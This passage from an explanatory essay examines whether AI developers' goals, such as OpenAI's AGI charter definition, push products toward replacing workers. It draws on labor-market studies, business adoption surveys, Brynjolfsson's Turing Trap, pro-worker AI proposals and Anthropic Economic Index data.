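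Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. It also kept widening until mid-2026, and remote work doesn't obviously explain why the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. But they concede that the gap shrinks when they control for education, partly predates ChatGPT, and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

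Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a firm used to hire 70 experienced people and 30 juniors a year, and AI leads it to hire 35 and 15. Junior hiring has halved, but juniors are still 30% of hires, so Lambert and Schindler's method would detect no effect. They say their findings concern only the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025. The causes may also interact. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate digital tasks, which made them easier for AI to take over.

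*AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* (Tedeschi, 2026) cites conflicting studies of AI's effect on young workers. One by US Census Bureau researchers found that initial employment fell by about five percentage points among graduates in the majors most exposed to AI, compared with less exposed majors. A Finnish study found no systematic displacement of young workers by AI. Tedeschi's own analysis of public US data found a strong effect from remote work and a weaker one from AI. He also notes that employment has fallen slightly more since 2019 among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI, than among young graduates. AI probably accounts for some of the gap in exposed occupations, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

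### Whether reaching AGI would be a milestone

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that reaching AGI isn't a milestone for the economy. They accept that AI could transform work as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they expect this to take decades, no matter when a developer announces AGI. They distinguish between building better models, turning them into products, early use of those products, and reorganizing work around them. Developers can build better models faster, but reorganizing work is the slowest part and happens in other firms.

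Their main example is electricity. A single steam engine once drove all the machines in a factory through belts and gears. At first, owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric one, which brought little benefit. The gains came when they realized they could send power wherever they wanted and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new training, new ways of hiring and new labor laws. Narayanan compares the failed first attempt to the idea of AI as a drop-in replacement for workers.

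He even agrees with one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement, as firms overcome the obstacles to using them.

The best reply is that a system that outperformed people at most paid work could do much of the redesigning itself, which an electric motor couldn't, because writing new procedures, connecting software and training staff are all paid work. A true drop-in worker would also require less redesign, as Aschenbrenner argued. New firms could build around AI from the start.

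How much this speeds up adoption depends on what causes the delay. Suppose adoption would take 40 years, as it did for electricity. If three-quarters of that time consists of work that AI can do ten times as fast, adoption takes 13 years. If only a quarter does, adoption takes 31 years, because the rest is spent waiting for regulators to decide, old contracts to expire or customers to trust the system. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for a system that does well on tests but fails unpredictably, since people would have to redesign work around its failures, but it is much weaker for a system that meets the charter definition.

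Current adoption figures don't settle the question, and they vary. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses that had used AI in the past two weeks at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The share was 24.6% in October, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, and 24.2% in the next survey, while the share that didn't know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The bureau had just replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" because of an order from President Trump, so the small fall may not reflect a change in use.

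Other surveys find far more AI use. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several from late 2025. The table adds the Census Bureau's figure weighted by employment, which counts a firm with 1,000 workers 100 times as heavily as a firm with 10.

| What the survey counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employment (Census Bureau) | 32% |
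| People in the labor force who use generative AI (Real-Time Population Survey) | 41% |
| US firms, weighted by employment (Atlanta Fed survey) | 78% |

Weighting matters because large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026, up from around 30% in February. But weighting can't explain why two weighted surveys produced figures of 32% and 78%. The wording of the questions and the choice of firms must matter too.

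Most of this use is shallow. In the Census Bureau's survey, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer parts of the business. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect shallow use early in a slow process. It also wouldn't surprise people who expect drop-in workers to spread quickly, because no such worker exists yet.

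Slow adoption only delays replacement, but the delay matters a great deal to the people affected. If 3% of an occupation's workers retire each year and nobody takes their place, the occupation shrinks by 46% in 20 years without any layoffs. If the same decline took two years, most of the jobs lost would be lost through layoffs of people in mid-career. Young people who wanted to enter the occupation lose out in both cases.

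Laws, unlike delays, can stop replacement altogether. A government could require a person to sign every tax return or forbid AI systems to own companies. Narayanan thinks that letting AI own companies and hire and fire people would be a political choice, and that it would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the AI did what its makers intended. Whether Premise 4 holds therefore depends partly on voters, and it is unclear how much influence they would keep if employers no longer needed them.

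### From lost jobs to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues give a pessimistic answer in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a breakthrough in AI or any system seizing power. They say this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Suppose a government gets $70 of every $100 in tax from wages and $30 from companies. A policy that puts many people out of work costs it a lot of money. If AI takes over most work and the split becomes $10 from wages and $90 from companies, the same policy costs it very little, and keeping AI companies happy matters much more. Workers can also strike, and officials can refuse illegal orders. They lose that power if AI replaces them, and an AI system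 that has replaced an official may do whatever its operator wants.

No one has to intend this outcome. Each employer saves money by using AI, each government that automates its offices provides cheaper services, and those that hold back fall behind their competitors. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think preventing it would take international coordination and extensive regulation, as well as more research.

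One objection is that people can have influence without having jobs. Politicians in most democracies listen closely to retired people because they vote. People without jobs could also own shares in AI companies or receive government payments such as pensions or a basic income. If they kept their votes and shared in the profits, they might have more time for politics than they do now.

Retired people show that an individual can have influence without a job. But they live in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their example is less reassuring about a whole population without jobs. Ownership doesn't always bring control either. Anthropic's public shareholders, for example, have none. Government transfers provide an income, but the government can cut them, and recipients without jobs can't strike in protest.

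Votes are the best of these protections, because people already have them and can use them to obtain the other two. For example, a country could set up a public fund with voting shares in AI companies while most people still have jobs and the bargaining power that comes with them. But votes only work if the people and machines that run the government carry out the result.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes another part of the argument, objecting that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. This is a serious weakness, because workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and may elect a government that slows AI down. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a country that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. Voters would then need their government to reach an agreement with other countries while it still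 depended on their work.

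## Does aiming at human work steer what gets built?

A goal that doesn't logically require job losses could still make them more likely. If OpenAI had defined AGI in 2018 as AI that makes workers better at their jobs, it might now be selling different products. People who believe this think developers choose benchmarks (standard tests) that fit their goal, train models to do well on them, and build products around what the models do well, which affects how employers use AI. The goal's influence can weaken at each of these four steps. If half of it carries through each step, only a sixteenth reaches employers.

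### From a goal to the workplace

The link from goals to benchmarks is the easiest to observe. OpenAI defined AGI by paid work and built GDPval to test AI on it. Google DeepMind's leaders define AGI by mental abilities, and its researchers proposed tests of those abilities. In both cases, the test matches the definition. But these are only two cases, and OpenAI might have built GDPval anyway because its customers wanted to know what the models could do. OpenAI also left GDPval out of the GPT-6 Astra launch, so it can't consider the test essential.

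According to Amodei, developers train their next model to close gaps, so benchmarks could direct training by exposing those gaps. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any one benchmark influences training, because a score can also rise when a model gets better at everything.

What a benchmark leaves out may affect what gets built more than what it includes. Suppose model A can do six of a bookkeeper's ten tasks alone and raises her output by 20% when she uses it. Model B can do only four alone but raises her output by 60%. A developer that tests only what models do alone will prefer A. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both score work that models do alone, which is cheaper to test. To discover B's advantage, the developer would have to pay bookkeepers to work with and without each model.

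The link from training to products is looser, because one model can support very different products. In a June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated the autonomy users gave it from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, averaged 0.37 points more than those in its chat and Cowork products. About two-thirds of the difference arose because users handed over more of the work on the same kinds of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so took a single prompt. Among sessions using Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. But users choose the product, and someone who wants to hand over a whole task is more likely to open Claude Code.

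Employers also make many of the decisions about whether a product automates work. Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 of its US business customers for a November 2026 report, summarized in Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. The interviewees described 100 internal tools they had built with AI, 80 of which automated tasks people used to do by hand. Only two companies said AI had eliminated a role and led to somebody losing a job, but about two-thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. The economists chose the companies for variety, so these proportions may not hold for employers in general. Still, the customers built these tools themselves from general-purpose products, and a developer's mission statement probably had little influence on what they built.

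### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes the best-known argument against copying human abilities in *The Turing Trap* (2022). In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if nobody could tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that many researchers and entrepreneurs have made human-like intelligence their goal ever since. He prefers "human-like" to "human-level" because intelligence has many dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator from the 1970s beats everyone at multiplication, and a chimpanzee beats us at some kinds of short-term memory.

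His central claim is that workers' bargaining power depends on whether software replaces them or helps them do more. Suppose the bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and software can now do the same work for $20. The owner of the building firm has a cheaper alternative, so the bookkeeper is in no position to ask for a raise. If the software instead helps her do something that neither could do alone, and this is worth another $30 an hour to the firm, the owner needs her more than before and she can bargain for part of the gain. Economists call the software a substitute for her in the first case and a complement to her in the second.

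Knowledge is an important source of this power. The bookkeeper knows that one supplier bills twice every December, and the owner can't use that knowledge without her. If she writes it down for an AI agent, the firm has a file it can copy and keep after she leaves. Brynjolfsson draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, in which people who control something indispensable get more income and more say in decisions. When knowledge moves from many people's heads into machines, a few owners can gain that income and influence.

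A government could tax those owners and share the money with everyone else. The trap is that people who were no longer needed to produce anything would have little power to stop the owners from ending the arrangement. Brynjolfsson compares this to free trade. Economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners became more powerful and didn't do it.

He also thinks copying people wastes much of what machines could do. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had a life of leisure, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. This objection is convincing against automating a fixed list of jobs but less so against AGI, since a system that outperformed people at most work would presumably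 outperform many inventors too.

According to Brynjolfsson, three groups have reasons to prefer substitution:

- **Technologists** need problems that are new, useful and possible to solve. If a person can already do something, they know it is possible. Names matter too: researchers called human-level systems "strong AI" and systems that help people "weak AI", and he thinks this helped draw many of the best minds to the former.
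- **Managers** can swap a machine into one task without redesigning the business, and can easily measure the result. Labor is the biggest cost in almost every company's budget, and many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring.
- **Policymakers** tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. A company that makes $1 billion with no staff also generates far less tax than one that makes the same profit with 1,000 workers.

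Only the technologists' reasons have much to do with goals. Even if every developer rewrote its mission, managers would still want to cut labor costs and the tax code would still favor machines. Brynjolfsson, who doesn't want to slow technology down, therefore proposes taxing labor no more heavily than capital, and perhaps less. One way to do this is to expand the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages. He also wants public support for training, because a company that trains a worker may lose her to a competitor.

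The essay explains why a goal could matter but doesn't measure how much it has mattered. Some of its evidence also predates today's models. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and two co-authors reported that machine learning couldn't do every task in any of 950 occupations, which Brynjolfsson took as a sign that whole jobs are very hard to automate. His later study of young workers supports the distinction between substitutes and complements, since employment fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks. But because that study looked at how people use AI, it doesn't provide evidence about how developers define it.

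### Pro-worker AI

"Augmentation" covers many things, some of which can lower a worker's pay. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) therefore use a stricter standard. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They divide technologies into five categories, drawing most of their examples from an electrician's work.

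| Category | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automation | A robot that installs cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-leveling | A blood oximeter, which lets a technician do a test that used to need several specialists | Rises for newcomers, may fall for the specialists | Ambiguous |
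| New task-creating | Ethernet and fiber optics, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises | Yes |

If a better tool lets an electrician install twice as much cable in an hour, but competition cuts the price of installation by 60%, she brings in 80% of what she used to (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), even though the tool has augmented her. Expertise is valuable only if it is necessary and scarce. US air traffic controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both jobs keep people safe, but almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days.

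Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The Automator shows an untrained person which screws to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's skill. The Assistant helps a trained mechanic diagnose harder faults, but also lets beginners compete for work that used to go to experienced colleagues. Mechanics use Liftoff to learn spacecraft maintenance, a growing field with few experts to displace. A developer could plausibly build all three on the same AI model. If so, the mechanics' future depends more on which tool the developer thinks is worth building than on what the model can do.

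By this standard, the bookkeeper's AI-assisted cash forecast is not clearly pro-worker. The forecast is new to her, but if accountants already sell forecasts to building firms, she is using the software to do some of their work. The software would create a new task only if it let her do something nobody had done for such firms before.

Acemoglu and colleagues don't think automation has to make workers unnecessary, mainly because new tasks can emerge. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940. In the first eight decades of the 20th century, workers' share of US income rose despite extensive automation. But new work doesn't always go to the people who need it. After 1980, automation displaced many factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs that often required more education.

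Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that today's AI is better suited to helping people than to working alone. A tool that works alone has to be almost flawless, while a stethoscope is useful to a doctor even though it is sometimes misleading. This argument depends on AI staying unreliable. As agents make fewer serious mistakes, employers will have less reason to keep an expert beside them, although they may still need people for new tasks.

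The real examples that Acemoglu and colleagues give show how hard it is to identify pro-worker AI in practice. Schneider Electric built an assistant that helps electricians and engineers find faults, and it reportedly halved the time its engineers need to write maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the assistant to increase demand for these workers because it lets them take on harder problems, but they acknowledge that there are no data on its wage effects. A company that gets its reports in half the time could also decide it needs fewer engineers.

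They give three reasons why the market might produce too little pro-worker AI: firms' and developers' incentives, path dependence and a belief in automation for its own sake. To see how incentives can fail, suppose an automation tool saves an employer $40,000 a year. Another tool creates a new kind of work worth $60,000, but the worker gains a skill that other employers want, so her pay rises by $35,000 and her employer keeps only $25,000. The employer would pay more for the automation tool, so the developer builds it even though it creates less value. Path dependence can reinforce the choice, because a developer that has already built automation tools has the staff and customers for more of them.

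The third reason concerns goals. Acemoglu and colleagues quote OpenAI's charter definition and write that AGI is central to the charters of several leading AI companies. They think the AI community is gripped by an ideology whose highest aim is machines able to exceed "all human capabilities", which goes well beyond the charter's "most economically valuable work". They also say that, as economists, they have little to say about how to change a field's ideology. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write only that the market failures "may lead to underinvestment". This caution is appropriate, because it is hard to show that developers have neglected profitable tools when nobody has built those tools.

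Their nine policy proposals mostly try to change incentives and institutions:

- **Public spending:** encourage pro-worker AI in health care and education, build AI expertise in government, fund worthwhile projects with grants, and hold competitions.
- **Markets:** stop the tax code from favoring investment in machines, and strengthen competition between companies.
- **Workers:** give them more influence over how employers use technology, protect their expertise from being taken without payment, and loosen licensing rules.

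Protecting expertise would address Brynjolfsson's worry about the bookkeeper's knowledge, because the firm might have to pay her for what it copied. Looser licensing could let a nurse with a good diagnostic tool do work that the law now reserves for doctors. That would help nurses and patients but expose doctors to more competition, so it is pro-worker only for some workers. Most of these policies could work even if the wording of a developer's goal had no effect on what gets built.

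### A different goal or a different metaphor

Other critics do want to change the goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose goals that serve scientific, engineering and social needs. It recommends that the field pursue several specific goals instead of one. If the field must have a unifying goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings".

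Specific goals have the advantage that people can check them and argue about them. A hospital and a developer could aim to halve medication errors without deciding whether a system counts as AGI. The unifying goal is much weaker, because a developer that sold the building firm a replacement for its bookkeeper could still say that it was benefiting the owner and his customers. Supporters of AGI can reply that one general system might help with thousands of specific goals, including many that nobody has yet thought to fund. That reply is persuasive for abilities like reading and reasoning, but it isn't a reason to require that the system also work alone.

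People discussing AI safety online have also criticized Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker". They argue that calling AI a worker encourages developers to build agents that are more autonomous than is best. Tools and limited services might do the same jobs more safely. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long favored this approach, proposes combining many AI services, each with a limited task. The building firm could use one service to read bills and another to match them to bank payments, while the bookkeeper decided what to do with the results.

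The worker metaphor is also useful, because people who think of AI only as a tool may underestimate what it can do and give it poor instructions. Switching between the two ways of thinking can help. A related criticism is that employers start from the job instead of the result they need. A company that needs accurate accounts creates a bookkeeper's job because it expects to hire a person. If it then asks for an artificial bookkeeper, it may miss a simpler solution, such as having suppliers send their bills in a format that needs no typing.

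This could leave the bookkeeper no better off, since better bills from suppliers could also eliminate her work. The case against worker language is therefore mainly about safety and good design, and only indirectly about jobs. It also has little direct evidence. Developers had strong reasons to build agents before Aschenbrenner wrote about drop-in workers, because customers will pay to have long tasks done. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous", which rules out tools, is a more likely influence at OpenAI.

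### Would other wording have made a difference?

People who doubt that developers' goals steer what gets built can point out that the same general ability can be used to help workers or to replace them. A model that can read a contract, notice an odd clause and explain it could help a lawyer or do some of her work without her. Anthropic's comparison of chat and Claude Code supports this, since people gave the same models different amounts of autonomy in the two products.

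But some abilities help some people more than others. Training a model to work for days without instructions mainly helps an employer who wants to hand over a task, while training it to notice what a user has misunderstood, or to teach her something, mainly helps the user. A developer with a limited budget has to decide how much effort to put into each, and its goal could affect that decision.

The commercial objection is harder to answer. Employers pay for lower costs whatever a developer calls its mission. Developers with differently worded goals have also changed their own workplaces in similar ways. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the company's employees. In OpenAI's research organization, the ratio was 3.1 to one, though the two companies may not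 count agents' hours in the same way. As agents spread, Anthropic produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, and junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Both companies have described their goals by comparing AI with human workers or experts, so the similarity between them can't show what a company with a very different goal would have done. Goals and incentives also affect each other. An ambitious goal can attract researchers who want to build autonomous systems and investors who then expect a return. Once customers are paying for agents, it may be impossible to say how much of a company's direction came from its original mission.

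Between April and June 2026, OpenAI shifted from talking about outperforming workers to talking about helping users, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. If the wording strongly and immediately affected what OpenAI built, its products should have moved away from doing people's work for them.

There is little sign of that. After the change, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July and announced its automated research intern in September. It also kept its earlier goal of building an automated researcher.

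The comparison is evidence against a quick effect but not a slow one. OpenAI had probably started developing ChatGPT Work before June, and it never withdrew the charter. The new wording may also have described an existing plan or been meant mainly for the public. In either case, the company's goal did not really change, so there was no effect of a change to measure.

### What the Anthropic Economic Index measures

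The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, gives the most detailed public evidence on whether people use one developer's models for automation or augmentation. For the March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February. They came from Claude.ai, its consumer service, and from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. A privacy-preserving system sorted the conversations into five types and showed the researchers only aggregate results.

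Two types of conversation count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, she asks Claude to do something and then tells it what to fix, for example by asking for a more casual email. The other three types count as augmentation: the user works on a task with Claude step by step, has Claude check her work, or learns about something.

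| Period | Where people used Claude | Reported split |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Claude.ai | 57% augmentation |
| 2025 | Claude Code | 79% automation, 21% augmentation |
| 2025 | API, by businesses | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | Claude.ai | 52% augmentation |
| February 2026 | Claude.ai | 53% augmentation |

The first and fourth figures come from Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), and PPC Land reported the last. The Claude Code figure comes from an Anthropic study reposted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, and the business figure from a 2025 Anthropic report. Anthropic's June 2026 report used newer conversations but focused on other measures, such as what people produced and how much autonomy they gave Claude.

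Augmentation's share of use on Claude.ai fell during 2025 and has since been roughly stable at just over half. Among businesses that used the API, automation was much more common in 2025. Its share had dropped sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic classified workflows. Claude Code, which by then made up much of the API's traffic, also splits a programming job into many small requests. The drop may therefore be weak evidence that businesses were delegating less.

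The stable share of augmentation on Claude.ai can also hide a shift towards automation, because programming has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, where people automate more of it. Suppose 53 of 100 conversations on Claude.ai are augmentation. Twenty programming conversations, half of them augmentation, then move to Claude Code, where all 20 become automation. Of the 80 that remain on Claude.ai, 43 are augmentation, or 54%. The published share has risen by a point, although augmentation across both products has fallen from 53% to 43%.

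The split is even less informative about jobs. In February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude.ai were personal and 12% were for coursework, so fewer than half were about paid work. Each conversation also counts equally, whether it saved somebody two minutes or two days. Anthropic can't see from a conversation what happens afterwards. Automating a task may free a self-employed bookkeeper to find another client, while augmentation may make an employee so productive that her employer doesn't replace a colleague who retires.

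Some patterns suggest that people are still involved in the most valuable work. In the June data, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, so users' contributions rose along with Claude's. According to the March report, people who had used Claude for at least six months were also more likely to work with it step by step and less likely to give it a whole task. They may have learned what worked, or people who signed up early may have been different to begin with.

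Anthropic has also started to ask users about their jobs, and linked about 9,700 survey responses to records of how the respondents used Claude. Those who automated the most were the most optimistic about their future pay and job security. But more than a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had over a 60% chance of losing their job within a year. These are the expectations of frequent Claude users, 30% of whom worked in computing or mathematics, so they can't replace payroll records. They do fit a pattern in which people who delegate to AI benefit, while their employers need fewer beginners.

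### Separating goals from incentives

Researchers could test whether a developer's goal affects what it builds by comparing developers that have different goals but sell to similar customers. Microsoft and OpenAI both sell AI to employers, but Microsoft says it is not aiming for a high degree of autonomy. Meta is a poorer match for OpenAI because it earns most of its money from advertising. For Microsoft and OpenAI, researchers could compare how often each company's office agents ask for approval by default, how easily a worker can take over, and whether the company tests how well people do with the agent as well as how well it does alone. But Microsoft also has a license to OpenAI's models, which could make the products similar for reasons unrelated to either company's goal.

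Researchers could also make better use of OpenAI's change of wording by comparing it with a rival whose wording stayed the same. Let *O*₁ and *O*₂ be the share of OpenAI's published tests that measure AI working alone, before and after the change, and let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the same shares for the rival. The estimated effect of the new wording is

(*O*₂ − *O*₁) − (*R*₂ − *R*₁).

If OpenAI's share fell from 90% to 70% and the rival's from 90% to 80%, the estimate would be a fall of ten percentage points. Subtracting the rival's change removes industry-wide trends, but not the effects of anything else that happened to OpenAI at the same time, such as its preparations for a stock market listing. A change in payroll taxes could be used to test the effect of incentives instead. If every developer's products then shifted in the same direction, whatever its goal, that would be evidence that incentives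 steer what gets built.

An experiment could vary both the goal and the financial incentive. Forty teams of programmers could get the same AI model, the same budget and a month to build a product for construction firms. Half would try to build an AI bookkeeper, and half an assistant for a human bookkeeper. Within each half, some teams would earn a bonus for reducing the firms' payrolls and the rest for increasing the firms' output. The researchers would then count how many of the ten bookkeeping tasks each product did without a person. The results might look like these invented ones.

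| Team's goal | Bonus for lower payroll | Bonus for higher output |
|---|---|---|
| Build an AI bookkeeper | 8 tasks | 6 tasks |
| Build a bookkeeper's assistant | 7 tasks | 4 tasks |

Here, the goal makes an average difference of 1.5 tasks and the bonus 2.5, so both matter, but money matters more. This is roughly what we would expect from Brynjolfsson's essay and the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, since most of the pressures they describe are financial. But a month-long experiment would probably underestimate the influence of goals, because it couldn't capture how a mission affects who joins a company and what they spend the next ten years building.
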